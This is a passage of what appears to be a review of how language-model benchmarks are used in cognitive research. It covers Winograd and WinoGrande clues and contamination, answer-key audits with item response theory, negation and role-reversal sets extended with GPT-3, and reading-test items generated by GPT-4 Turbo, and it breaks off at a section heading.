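Scoring by pairs lowers the results by 10 and 13 points. With the nouns removed, the model still got 40% of the Winograd pairs right, above the 25% expected from guessing. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the expert-written Winograd set contains many unintended clues and WinoGrande far fewer.

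The clues account for at most part of the model's success, since it solved about twice as many pairs when it saw the full text. Removing the nouns is also not a clean control. Someone who reads that one thing doesn't fit into another because "it" is too large, and must choose between a trophy and a suitcase, can use common sense to work out that the suitcase is probably the container. Elazar and colleagues expected people to fail on the shortened sentences but did not test this. The version with only the pronoun's clause gives away less, and scores on it were closer to chance.

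Elazar and colleagues drew their strongest conclusion from models without any training on the task. They gave these models sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too" with the last word hidden, and compared the probabilities of "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, the best of six models chose the right word in 58.7% of the sentences and in both sentences of 20.8% of the pairs. It therefore chose the same word both times in about three quarters of the pairs, so it mostly preferred one of the words whatever the subject. Elazar and colleagues describe the models as performing at random, but on the original Winograd sentences the same model got 57.6% of the pairs right, and 54.8% without the sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had marked as flawed. The description "random" holds only if WinoGrande is the better test. Elazar and colleagues believe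 it is because it has fewer clues, but they also mention that its sentences are less natural, which could equally explain low scores for models that had never trained on such sentences.

### Copies of the sentences in the training data

Word association doesn't explain one result in *Back to Square One*. RoBERTa got the trophy pair right even with the nouns or the first clause missing, although trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. Elazar and colleagues found the sentence on three websites that discuss the test, two of which were in a public web archive that was probably part of RoBERTa's training data. RoBERTa could therefore have memorized this item, the best known in the test.

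According to Gevers and colleagues, 58% of the Winograd sentences appear in RedPajama, a large public collection of training data, and about 30% appear in another, The Pile. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched such collections for benchmark items but counted only exact matches, so its method misses reworded copies.

It is less clear how much copies of the test sentences in the training data improve a model's score. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI reported that 132 Winograd schemas were in the training data, though in a different format. GPT-3 scored only 2.6% lower on the sentences that the search for overlap had not flagged. By contrast, *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) found that accuracy dropped significantly when the test sentences had little overlap with the training text.

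Gevers and colleagues had five language models reword each WinoGrande sentence so that the blank came at the end, then chose the best version of each and corrected 433 of them by hand. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the reworded sentences, by 6 to 12 percentage points. On a sample of 100 sentences from the original Winograd set, rewording lowered scores by 18 to 32 points. Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70% on WinoGrande and from 88% to 66% on the Winograd sentences.

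The larger drop on the famous sentences suggests that exposure to them in training had raised those scores. But exposure can't explain the drop on WinoGrande. Only 22 of its validation sentences appeared in RedPajama, mostly because academic papers had quoted them, and models trained on RedPajama did not do significantly better on those 22. The Pile contained none of the validation sentences, and models trained on it still lost up to 11 points.

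The rewording also moved the blank from the middle of the sentence to the end, which changed the scoring. When the blank is in the middle, the partial score compares how probable the same following words are after each noun. When the blank is at the end, no words follow it, so Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers themselves. They consider this a cleaner measure of what a model has understood. But it puts a rare or long answer such as "baby bottle" at a disadvantage against "toy", a problem the partial score avoids. In a sample of 100 reworded sentences, all three annotators accepted only 85. Rewording the sentences but leaving the blank in the middle would show how much of the drop comes from the scoring.

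### What solving the schemas proves

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume a task requires the method people use for it. People use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, but a model's right answer shows common sense only if there is no other way to reach that answer, which the makers of the test had never shown. Models could get some of the answers through word association, unintended clues or copies in the training text. In an email to Davis in February 2011, the psychologist and computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task without solving the problem of understanding.

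Some of the evidence favours the models. Training RoBERTa on WinoGrande also improved its score on COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. RoBERTa scored 84.4% on COPA after training on WinoGrande alone, 86.4% after training on COPA alone and 90.6% after training on both. A trick that works only for pronouns would not have helped on COPA. Sakaguchi and colleagues were cautious about this result, however, because the two tests may share the same flaws.

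Kocijan and colleagues also point out that the models that answered correctly often couldn't pick the correct explanation for their answer, and they saw little evidence of reliable common sense in the systems of 2022. Those systems are long out of date, and measuring what their successors can do would take a different test. The lesson about methods doesn't depend on the state of the models, and it also applies to failures. We can't infer anything about a model's common sense from a low score on the sentence about the duel.

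### Reading abilities off other benchmarks

Other researchers have used existing datasets to study larger questions about how models think, such as the debate over emergent abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire without specific training. In 2024 Sheng Lu and colleagues asked whether these are new abilities or the result of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They tested 18 models, with 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks and concluded that the apparent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Given the sizes of the models tested, the result may not hold for today's models. The conclusion also depends on what counts as an ability, since learning a task from a few examples is itself an ability, and psychologists would probably treat it as a sign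 of intelligence in people.

Raj Sanjay Shah and colleagues used test collections in 2024 to compare how models change during training with how children develop. They gave ten families of models tasks on numbers, language, concepts and abstract reasoning, and tested saved copies from different stages of training where these were available. Each family had a period of training when its models most resembled people. Further training made them better at predicting text but not more human-like. A study like this needs material that a program can run and score hundreds of times. But a single score for resemblance can hide the fact that a model and a child make different mistakes.

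*Triangulating LLM Progress* examined how far standard benchmarks reflect particular abilities. It compared benchmarks with interactive games, such as one in which a player describes a word without using certain other words, and with tests of abilities such as working memory. The games distinguished strong from weak models better than the benchmarks did. Scores on causal and logical reasoning correlated with both benchmarks and games, while scores on executive functions and social skills correlated more closely with the games. A high benchmark average is therefore better evidence of a model's reasoning than of its social skills. These correlations, like those for NeuroCognition, come from a limited number of models.

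### Labelling questions by the abilities they demand

If one score mixes several abilities, researchers can label each question with the abilities it requires and score each ability separately. In a 2025 paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question, had a language model rate questions from 63 tasks, and used the ratings to build ability profiles of 15 models. The profiles also predicted which new questions a model would get right, and this kind of prediction is the best check on such labels.

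Gevers and colleagues used a simpler scheme for WinoGrande, with five kinds of common sense: physical, social, numerical, temporal and spatial. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first writes out the reasoning behind the answer to each sentence. The larger GPT-4o then reads the sentence with this reasoning and assigns one or more labels. In one sentence, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". The reasoning is that Robert got up three hours later and school presumably starts at the same time for both, so "he" is Robert. "Temporal" clearly applies, and "numerical" is defensible because the answer depends on comparing nine with six.

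Borderline cases like this one limit the method. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels on 100 sentences at a kappa of 0.64, and agreement was lowest for the numerical label, at 0.58. Gevers and colleagues dropped a sixth label, "causal", because it applied to every sentence.

The labels did not reveal a stable profile of strengths across models. The large Llama 2 model scored between 75% and 79% on all five categories. Spatial questions were the easiest for Google's Gemma 2 models, while physical ones were the easiest for Meta's older OPT models. Most of the sentences were physical or social, so scores for the other three categories are less certain. The labels also describe what a person would need to know, and the scores don't show whether a model uses the same knowledge, which the Winograd sentences had also left open.

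### Large samples, known scores and wrong answers

Existing benchmarks have thousands of questions and published scores for many models, so a researcher who reuses one can detect small differences that a test with 16 stories or 273 sentences is too small to detect. But the published scores are not always comparable. Google reported 83.7% on WinoGrande for its Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, while Gevers and colleagues measured 66%, lower than their score for the model a third of its size. They could not tell whether published figures refer to the validation set or the test set, and a different scoring method may explain much of the gap.

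Reuse also copies mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. *Item response theory* is a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

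Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. c is the chance that a very weak model, which may be guessing, answers correctly, and d is the chance that a very strong model does. d should be close to 1 if the answer key is correct, but if the key is wrong, stronger models choose the keyed answer less often because they find the true one.

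Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged it if the second version explained the answers better. This flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those left after removing uninformative ones, mainly questions on which all the ordinary models agreed. They then used GPT-5.4 to check the answer keys. It classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. Because there were many more unflagged questions, the method probably missed more than 500 faulty ones.

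The faults were very unevenly spread. Only 26 of about 6,200 questions from two mathematics benchmarks were flagged, but the share was much higher in benchmarks that ask which of several answers people would prefer, reaching 32% in one subset. Many of the answer keys in these preference benchmarks came from mechanical rules. One key marks as correct an answer saying that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. The makers of new benchmarks had copied other errors from older ones without checking.

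Such an audit has limits for research on thinking. GPT-5.4 is also a strong model and may favor the same answers as the models whose answers raised the flag. Strong models can also all choose the same plausible wrong answer to a correctly keyed question, which produces the same data as a wrong key. Such questions would particularly interest a psychologist, so Land and Bikel rightly treat the flags as a list for people to review. Their audit did not cover the Winograd sentences or WinoGrande, where the evidence of faults comes from human readers.

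Land and Bikel also found a possible sign of contamination. A model that has learned a benchmark's answers should agree with the wrong ones too. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with the apparently wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not inspect its training data, and the model may instead have learned the same habits of judgement that produced the keys.

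Standard benchmarks are popular, so their questions are likely to appear in training data, but this contamination affects some scores more than others. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated how many test questions had similar text in the models' training data and how much this might have raised the scores. It counted 95% of the questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as contaminated, and estimated gains of 26 to 41 points. For Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it counted 52% as contaminated but estimated virtually no gain. Two common-sense tests, PiQA and HellaSwag, had both high contamination and high estimated gains. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models in the first Llama family mostly gained more from the same amount of contamination. A larger model can therefore seem to reason better on a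 contaminated test partly because it has memorized more.

Human results for standard benchmarks are often missing, and those that exist can be misleading. The 94% human accuracy reported for WinoGrande is the accuracy of a majority vote among three crowd workers on each question. If the workers' errors were independent, a single worker would score about 85%. Their errors probably cluster on the same bad sentences, so a single worker's accuracy is likely somewhat higher. For the original Winograd sentences, studies with different participants and methods have reported human accuracy between 86.5% and 96.5%. A model that scores 90% is therefore above or below human level depending on which study is used for comparison.

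## Negation and role reversal: small psycholinguistic sets extended by GPT-3

WinoGrande imitated an expert-written test with sentences from crowd workers. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to extend two small sets of sentences from psychology experiments. The paper gives the scores of 22 language models on the original and the new sentences, so it comes unusually close to directly comparing expert material with an imitation of it.

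### What readers expect before they have time to think

The N400 is a brain response that electrodes on the scalp register about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word. It is weaker when the reader expected the word. The N400 usually agrees with cloze probability, the share of people who fill in a blank with that word. But people filling in a blank can take their time, and in some experiments the two measures disagree. Ettinger (2020) collected sentences from such experiments in *What BERT Is Not*, expecting them to be hard for models too.

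One set comes from a 1983 study by Ira Fischler and colleagues. After "A robin is a", readers' N400 was weaker for "bird" than for "tree", as expected. After "A robin is not a", it was still weaker for "bird", although that makes the sentence false. The set has 18 nouns like "robin", each with and without "not". It has no cloze norms, and people could finish "A robin is not a ..." with almost any noun, so Ettinger used the truth of the sentence as the standard.

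The other set comes from an experiment by Wing-Yee Chow and three colleagues. Readers saw "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served", or the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" swapped. People with time to think adjust to the swap. On average, the share who supplied a given verb was 23 percentage points higher in the order that suits it. But the N400 at the verb was about the same in both orders.

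In *Prediction as memory retrieval*, Chow, Momma and colleagues (2016) compare swapping the nouns with replacing one of them. Changing "which tenant the landlord had evicted" to "which realtor the landlord had evicted" affected the cloze answers as much as a swap did, but it also changed the N400. Chow and colleagues conclude that readers first use information about who is involved, and only later information about who did what to whom. In a Mandarin version, when an extra phrase before the verb gave readers more time, the swap did change the N400.

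Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015), in *Prediction during sentence comprehension is more than a sum of lexical associations*, accept the data but explain them differently. In their view, the words "waitress" and "customer" bring a restaurant to mind in either order, so readers expect "served" both times. Only 60 pairs of sentences are enough for this debate because the sentences in each pair use the same words and differ only in which noun comes first.

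### Ettinger's results for BERT

Ettinger tested two sizes of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it, on the sentences. Ettinger kept the 88 of Chow's 120 sentences that BERT could complete with a single word from its vocabulary. The tests measured top-five accuracy, the share of sentences for which the most common human answer was among BERT's five most probable words, and sensitivity, the share of cases in which BERT gave a good ending a higher probability than a bad one.

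On the role sentences, the larger BERT reached a top-five accuracy of 37.5% and the smaller one 27.3%. In the sensitivity test, the larger model gave the verb a higher probability in the right order than in the swapped order 86.4% of the time, and the smaller one did so 75% of the time. But the differences were often tiny, and when Ettinger required a gap of at least 0.01 in probability, the figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. Ettinger concluded that BERT can tell the two orders apart, though less sharply than people, and that its low accuracy comes from weak knowledge of events or of what the roles imply.

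Ettinger also tested which words BERT relied on by replacing "customer" or "waitress" with an empty word such as "one" or "other". The larger model's accuracy fell to around 20%, while the smaller model's fell by at most five points. The smaller model was therefore mostly predicting the verb from one of the two nouns.

The negation result became the best-known part of the paper. In affirmative sentences, both models always gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one, such as "bird" over "tree" after "A robin is a". They preferred the same endings after negated versions such as "A robin is not a", so they chose the true ending in 0% of the negated sentences. BERT's output here resembles the readers' N400, but Ettinger was testing which information BERT uses, not whether it processes sentences as people do.

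The models did better on eight more natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", which a person might well complete with "easy". Both models gave the true ending a higher probability in seven or all eight of them. In the 2019 preprint of the paper, Ettinger suggested that such statements are more frequent in the training data. Eight sentences are too few to show how far that success extends.

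### Writing 750 pairs of each kind

Ettinger acknowledged that the sets were small, and *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) gives the same caveat about psycholinguistic sentences in general. Shivagunde and colleagues wanted to make the sets larger with little effort.

The negation set was extended in two ways. The first was to fill the template "A/An [noun] is a/an [category]" with words from lists that psychologists had published in 1969 and 1983, which gave 770 pairs. Each pair consists of an affirmative sentence and a negated one with a different category, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". The second was to give GPT-3 an instruction and four example pairs and ask for more. Of the 12,000 sentences generated, 1,500 were kept; 62.5% of the output repeated earlier sentences and another 15% consisted of empty lines. Generating them cost about $30.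 GPT-3's sentences use 63 different category words, compared with 23 in the template sentences.

The original role-reversal experiment supplied no further word lists, so only GPT-3 could extend that set. GPT-3 generated 4,700 sentences for $25. Shivagunde and colleagues discarded 68% of them, including duplicates, sentences without a partner and odd sentences such as "The camper reported which book the girl had eaten", which left 750 pairs.

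Even after manual cleaning, the new sentences are not as good as Chow's. The example prompt in Shivagunde and colleagues' paper contains "The doctor treated which patient the nurse had examined", which is ungrammatical because "treated", unlike "forgot", cannot introduce an indirect question. Some of the new pairs also have the same target verb in both orders, so a model that ignores the roles can get both sentences right.

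### Lower accuracy and higher sensitivity

The table shows the top-five accuracy for six of the 22 models. ALBERT is a variant of BERT with fewer parameters. GPT-3's scores are for a prompt without instructions.

| Model | Roles, original | Roles, GPT-3 | Negation set, original | Negation set, template | Negation set, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 27.3% | 20.3% | 100% | 58.4% | 55.3% |
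| BERT, larger | 37.5% | 21.5% | 100% | 65.1% | 53.8% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 55.7% | 26.1% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 53.7% |
| ALBERT v2, largest | 50.0% | 29.0% | 100% | 42.9% | 45.3% |
| GPT-2, largest | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 63.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3 | 44.4% | 24.6% | 94.4% | 65.9% | 63.3% |

Accuracy fell for every model except the four sizes of GPT-2, and the models' ranking changed. RoBERTa scored highest on the original role-reversal sentences, and ALBERT scored highest on the new ones. On the affirmative sentences, GPT-3 overtook BERT and ALBERT.

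Shivagunde and colleagues followed Ettinger in measuring accuracy only on the affirmative sentences of the negation sets, because the negated ones have no single right answer. The fall from 100% to 55% therefore means that BERT named the target category less often in sentences like "A robin is a ...", not that it handled negation worse. Their rules for the set allow either "bird" or "animal" as the target for a robin, so a sensible answer can count as wrong. Two people, who presumably knew the categories, completed a sample of 100 sentences from each set and matched the target 58.5% of the time on the template sentences and 45.5% on GPT-3's.

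Only the sensitivity score measures how models respond to negation, and it rose for most of them. The smaller BERT scored 16.7% on the original small set, 53.5% on the template sentences and 35.9% on GPT-3's sentences. Shivagunde and colleagues infer that the small set had made models such as BERT look less sensitive than they are.

That inference is only partly sound. The original score of 16.7% means 3 pairs out of 18, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. Chance could explain the rise on GPT-3's sentences but probably not the rise on the template sentences. More importantly, the two studies define "sensitivity" differently. Ettinger tested whether the true ending was more probable than the false one. Shivagunde and colleagues counted how often the model's most probable word changed when they added "not". The larger BERT's first choice was "bird" after "A robin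 is a" and "robin" after "A robin is not a". This counts as sensitivity, although both words make the negated sentence false. The new scores are thus compatible with Ettinger's finding that BERT never gave the true ending the higher probability.

More recent work also finds that the two measures can diverge. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models had near-perfect accuracy on positive prompts and all were significantly worse on negated ones, yet "not" consistently shifted their probabilities. Results also depend on the kind of sentence. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) counts a failure whenever a familiar association outweighs the negation. By that measure, the smallest GPT-2 failed on all sentences about capital cities but on only 60% of those about abilities. All the sentences in the extended negation sets have the form "X is (not) a Y", so 750 pairs are no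 more informative than 18 about how a model handles negation in other kinds of sentences.

### The zeros for GPT-2

According to the table, GPT-2's five best guesses never included the right category on the 18 original sentences, but they included it 64% of the time on the template sentences, which are built the same way. All four sizes of GPT-2 show this pattern. Even the smallest scored 48% on the template sentences, and a model with that success rate would miss all 18 originals less than once in 100,000 tries.

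Shivagunde and colleagues attribute the original scores to Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, but that paper's table of top-five accuracy does not include GPT-2. *Life after BERT* does report GPT-2 results from comparing the probabilities of good and bad endings, and there the model scored 61% to 78% on the affirmative sentences. The zeros probably stand for missing results or come from formatting. For example, GPT-2 distinguishes "bird" from the same word with a space in front, so a program that looks for one can miss the other.

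Such details matter a lot on these sets. On another of Ettinger's sets, Lialin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 3% to 52.9% by putting a full stop after the blank. The zeros also distort the 2023 paper's conclusion that models that read only from left to right improved on the larger sets. GPT-3 is the only other model of this type, and its scores fell.

### What the power figures compare

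Shivagunde and colleagues measured each set's statistical power, meaning how reliably it can separate its two best models. Extending the role set raised power from 0.26 to 0.72. For the affirmative sentences of the negation set, power rose from 0.01 to 1.00 with sentences written by GPT-3, but only to 0.04 with sentences generated from a template. They conclude that the sets written with GPT-3 are dramatically more reliable.

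They used McNemar's test, which considers only the sentences that one model gets right and the other wrong. For large sets, the result depends approximately on

z = gap in accuracy × √(number of sentences / share of sentences on which only one model is right)

and a gap counts as significant if z exceeds 1.96. Suppose two models differ by 2.9 points, as ALBERT and RoBERTa do on the new role sentences, and only one of them is right on 18% of the sentences. With 1,500 sentences, z is about 2.65 on average, and the test detects the gap roughly three times out of four. With 88 sentences, z is about 0.64, and the test detects it one time in ten. So the extension brings a real gain.

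However, power also depends on the gap between the two models being compared, not only on the quality of the set. On the original affirmative sentences, three models tied at 100%, so there was no difference to detect. On the template sentences, GPT-3 led BERT by only 0.8 points, too small a gap for 770 sentences to detect reliably. The template set's low power therefore does not mean that its sentences are worse than those GPT-3 generated. Even the power of 0.72 for the role sentences seems to apply to the comparison of ALBERT and RoBERTa, the two best models in the paper's main table. In the appendix's full table, an older ALBERT is half a point behind the winner, and the power for that pair would be around 0.07.

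The power of 1.00 is hard to reconcile with the published scores. GPT-3 leads T5 by 2.4 points on the sentences GPT-3 wrote, but a gap of 2.3 points on the template sentences gave a power of only 0.23. The largest T5 has identical scores on the two sets at all four cut-offs (the first 1, 5, 10 and 20 guesses), so one row was probably copied from the other by mistake. If T5's real score on GPT-3's sentences was lower, the runner-up was BERT, eight points behind GPT-3, and a test with 750 sentences would almost always detect a gap of that size.

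### Whether people can guess the verb

The stronger objection to the large role set is that its sentences have no answer that people share. When the two people completed 100 of the new sentences, they gave the target verb only 10% of the time, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.07, hardly above chance. It is unclear whether kappa was calculated on the words they wrote or only on which sentences they got right, but the objection holds either way. After "The librarian documented which journalist the celebrities had", a person who understands who did what could write "avoided", "met", "sued" or "hired".

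A model can fail on such items for the same reason. When GPT-3 wrote a sentence, it picked one of many suitable verbs, partly at random, and later it had to guess which one. Its score of 24.6% on its own sentences, which Shivagunde and colleagues find striking, is therefore less strange than it sounds.

Chow's sentences were not easy to predict either. Kim and colleagues point out that only about 25% to 28% of people gave the verbs that the experiment treated as predictable. This is more than twice the 10% for the new sentences, and BERT's scores fell by similar proportions. Its first guess was right on 14.8% (smaller model) and 13.6% (larger model) of the original sentences, and on 6.7% and 9.1% of the new ones. The comparison is rough, because the 25% to 28% refers to Chow's full set and the 10% comes from two people. Psychologists normally ask many more people, such as the 35 native speakers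 who supplied the norms for the Dutch sentences in *Encouraging prediction during production facilitates subsequent comprehension*.

Ettinger's results point the same way. The larger BERT's top-five accuracy was 28% on the original sentences where at most 17% of people gave the most common answer, and 53% on those where more than a third did. The new sentences resemble the first group, and BERT's 21.5% on them is not far from 28%. So most of the fall could come from the new sentences being harder for everybody to predict, with no change in how well the model tracks roles.

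The published comparison with people also uses different cut-offs for people and models. The human score of 10% is for a single answer, while the models' 29% or 24.6% allows five guesses. On first guesses alone, the best model, an ALBERT, scored 12.2% and GPT-3 scored 7.7%, with people in between. Nobody asked the two people for five verbs each, so the models' top-five scores have no human equivalent.

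Research on human readers also suggests that a wrong verb doesn't necessarily mean a failure to track roles. Lee (2025), in *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing*, studied adults and children who seem to expect a verb that fits the reversed roles. Lee concludes that they generally understand the context well, and that errors tend to arise later, when they have to fit a new word into a context that created only weak expectations.

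### Measuring roles without guessing a word

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, avoided the guessing problem by going back to Chow's sentences and comparing the same verb in both orders:

surprisal effect = log₂ P(verb | right order) − log₂ P(verb | swapped order)

A value of 1 means that the model gives "served" twice the probability when the waitress does the serving, whether "served" is its first guess or its fiftieth. Swapping the nouns had a weak effect in versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and no effect in the smallest GPT-2. Replacing a noun had a larger effect, as it does on the human N400.

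Lee and colleagues also used items from a 2005 experiment by Kim and Osterhout. People's N400 responses do not distinguish "The hearty meal was devoured" from "The hearty meal was devouring", but this contrast had by far the largest effect in every model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models were using the verb's ending rather than the roles. They had only 120 pairs of one kind and 96 of the other, but they could show this difference between models and people because both experiments had recorded the N400 for their items.

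The 88 original role sentences are much less useful for ranking models. RoBERTa led the older ALBERT by 49 correct answers to 47. The 1,500 new sentences can separate models that are three points apart, but they measure how well a model guesses the verb GPT-3 happened to choose, and a model can do this well by knowing which verbs often go with "journalist". Shivagunde and colleagues could not compute a sensitivity score for the new sentences, because some pairs have the same verb in both orders, so they could not check whether a model used the roles at all.

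Researchers could still use many of the new sentences to test the surprisal effect. People would only have to judge whether the verb fits one order clearly better than the other, instead of guessing the verb. That requirement would exclude a sentence in the example prompt, "The teacher lectured which student the class had ignored", because a student can ignore a class as easily as a class can ignore a student. The sentence is also ungrammatical.

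## Reading and grammar items written or checked by language models

People could not guess the verbs that GPT-3 used in its role-reversal sentences. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a newer model might write better items, or at least filter out bad ones. Researchers have since tested newer models on both tasks and compared the results with human work on the same tests.

### Rewriting two reading tests

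In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, write new versions of two reading tests. In both, a model answers a question about a Wikipedia passage.

CondaQA, which Ravichander and Marasović helped create, tests negation. One passage reports that a fire destroyed nearly everything Parsons owned except a guitar and a car, and the reader has to work out whether he could use the guitar afterwards. Each question comes with four versions of its passage: the original, a paraphrase, one in which the negation applies to something else (the guitar burns too), and one without the negation. A model that answers correctly on all four is probably not just matching words.

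DROP tests reasoning about quantities. One passage lists auction prices for paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat, and a question can ask the reader to count or compare them. Other researchers later modified some questions to require an extra step, a change called a compositional edit.

Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions that crowd workers had received for the original tests. Few of the resulting questions followed the instructions, so the researchers wrote new prompts that split the job into steps. For CondaQA, the model had to find what the passage negates, reverse the negation, consider what follows from it, and then write a question. The question had to concern the negated statement, ask about something it implies, have a valid type of answer and avoid repeating the negation. Even so, only 6 of the first 16 questions were valid for CondaQA, and 4 of 16 for DROP.

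The researchers then asked the model for eight questions per passage, had it check each one against the requirements, and kept the first that passed. After each round, one researcher read 16 results and revised the prompt. For CondaQA, filtering out questions that repeated the negation was crucial. For DROP, it helped to show the model nine kinds of numerical reasoning and ask for a question of each kind. A similar list made the CondaQA questions much worse, so a prompt that works for one test may not work for another.

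After the last repair, all 16 DROP questions in the small sample were valid, but only 88.7% were in a larger one. The researchers may have tuned the prompt to the small sample, which would explain the difference. For CondaQA, only 72.8% of 114 questions were valid after all the filtering, and someone had to read every question to find the faulty ones. GPT-4 Turbo also rewrote the passages. It paraphrased and removed negations well, but it was worse at changing what a negation covers, and its compositional edits for DROP were poor.

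### Sixteen researchers compare the items

Sixteen NLP researchers then saw human and generated items side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better followed the original guidelines. Gill and colleagues report that the researchers often preferred the generated items, but the difference over all pairs was small. Of 31 pairs of CondaQA questions, the researchers preferred the generated question in 11 and the human one in 10, and the rest were ties. For DROP, they preferred the generated question in 8 pairs and the human one in 6, and more than half of the pairs were ties. For compositional edits, they preferred the human version in 11 pairs and the generated one in 6.

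The preference looks much stronger, 53% to 20% for CondaQA questions, in the pairs where both the researcher and one of the paper's authors considered the generated question valid. But this comparison favours the model, because it excludes GPT-4 Turbo's failures and keeps the crowd workers'.

The researchers accepted only 58% of the human CondaQA questions as valid, compared with 65% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that crowd workers read the rules more loosely and added some flair, and that small departures stand out next to an item that follows the rules exactly. GPT-4 Turbo's questions therefore met the written guidelines about as well as the human ones did.

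### Easier for most models

Gill and colleagues compared difficulty using only generated items that one of them had judged valid. They paid 59 people to answer these and kept the items on which at least two of three people agreed. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, so verifying a generated test costs more than writing it.

The table shows five models' scores on human-written and generated items. DROP scores measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, where 100 is a perfect match.

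| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | All four passages right, human | All four passages right, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
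| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The models did better on generated questions than on human-written ones in nearly every comparison. The main exception is Llama 3.3, which gained almost nothing on single CondaQA questions and got all four passages right much less often with generated material. Qwen2.5 also did not improve on this stricter measure. The ranking of the models stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o came last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones.

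The CondaQA results are based on about 59 generated questions, so each question counts for nearly two points. GPT-4o's 14-point gain could still be partly due to chance, and the new ranking is even more likely to be. The DROP gains of 17 to 24 points are too large to be due to chance.

The DROP comparison has a different weakness in that its human questions were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 84.8 on the generated questions and 83.1 when Gill and colleagues gave it 1,000 ordinary questions from the original test. The human questions in the comparison came from the small group for which compositional edits exist, and the researchers could not find out what made them so difficult. They did rule out the lack of partial credit for numerical answers, because such questions were more common in the generated set (97%) than in the human sample (77%), which should have made the generated set harder.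 GPT-4 Turbo's questions were thus much easier than the human questions on the same passages, but about as hard as DROP questions in general.

Gill and colleagues also describe the two-out-of-three rule only for the generated questions, so an ambiguous human-written question could stay in and look difficult. This could account for several points of the difference, but not all of it, since people answer about 92% of the original CondaQA questions correctly.

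### Following the rules and testing less

Guidelines for writing test items set a minimum standard, so items that meet them can still differ in how much reasoning they require. For example, a CondaQA question must concern an implication of a negated statement. For a passage in which Parsons's guitar survives a fire, "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" meets this requirement. So does this invented question: "If Parsons had wanted to earn some money playing in the street the day after the fire, would he have had to borrow an instrument first?" The invented question also requires the reader to see that playing in the street takes an instrument, and that Parsons would not have had to borrow one because his guitar survived. A checker who goes by the guidelines gives both questions the same mark, and may even prefer the shorter one because it is easier to see that it complies.

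The lengths of the questions are consistent with this. Human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, and generated ones averaged 18. About two thirds of the human questions were longer than 20 words, compared with a quarter of the generated ones. Longer questions are not necessarily harder, but a question that sets up a situation needs more words than one that asks about the passage directly.

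The production process may also have favored easier questions. Each filter used a language model to judge whether a question met a requirement. A model is more likely to approve a question when it can follow the question's connection to the passage, so the subtlest questions were the least likely to pass. Gill and colleagues leave open whether their step-by-step prompts and filters made the questions more valid but also easier.

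One way to make generated tests harder is to keep only the items that models get wrong. DROP's makers did something similar in 2019, accepting only questions that a reading model of the time could not answer, so the human-written test was filtered for difficulty, unlike the generated one. But such a filter also keeps questions that are wrong or ambiguous, and critics argue that it makes tests unnatural. Gill and colleagues expect that raising the difficulty through better prompting would take many rounds of writing, checking and paying people for answers, which would use up most of the savings.

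### Newer models as writers

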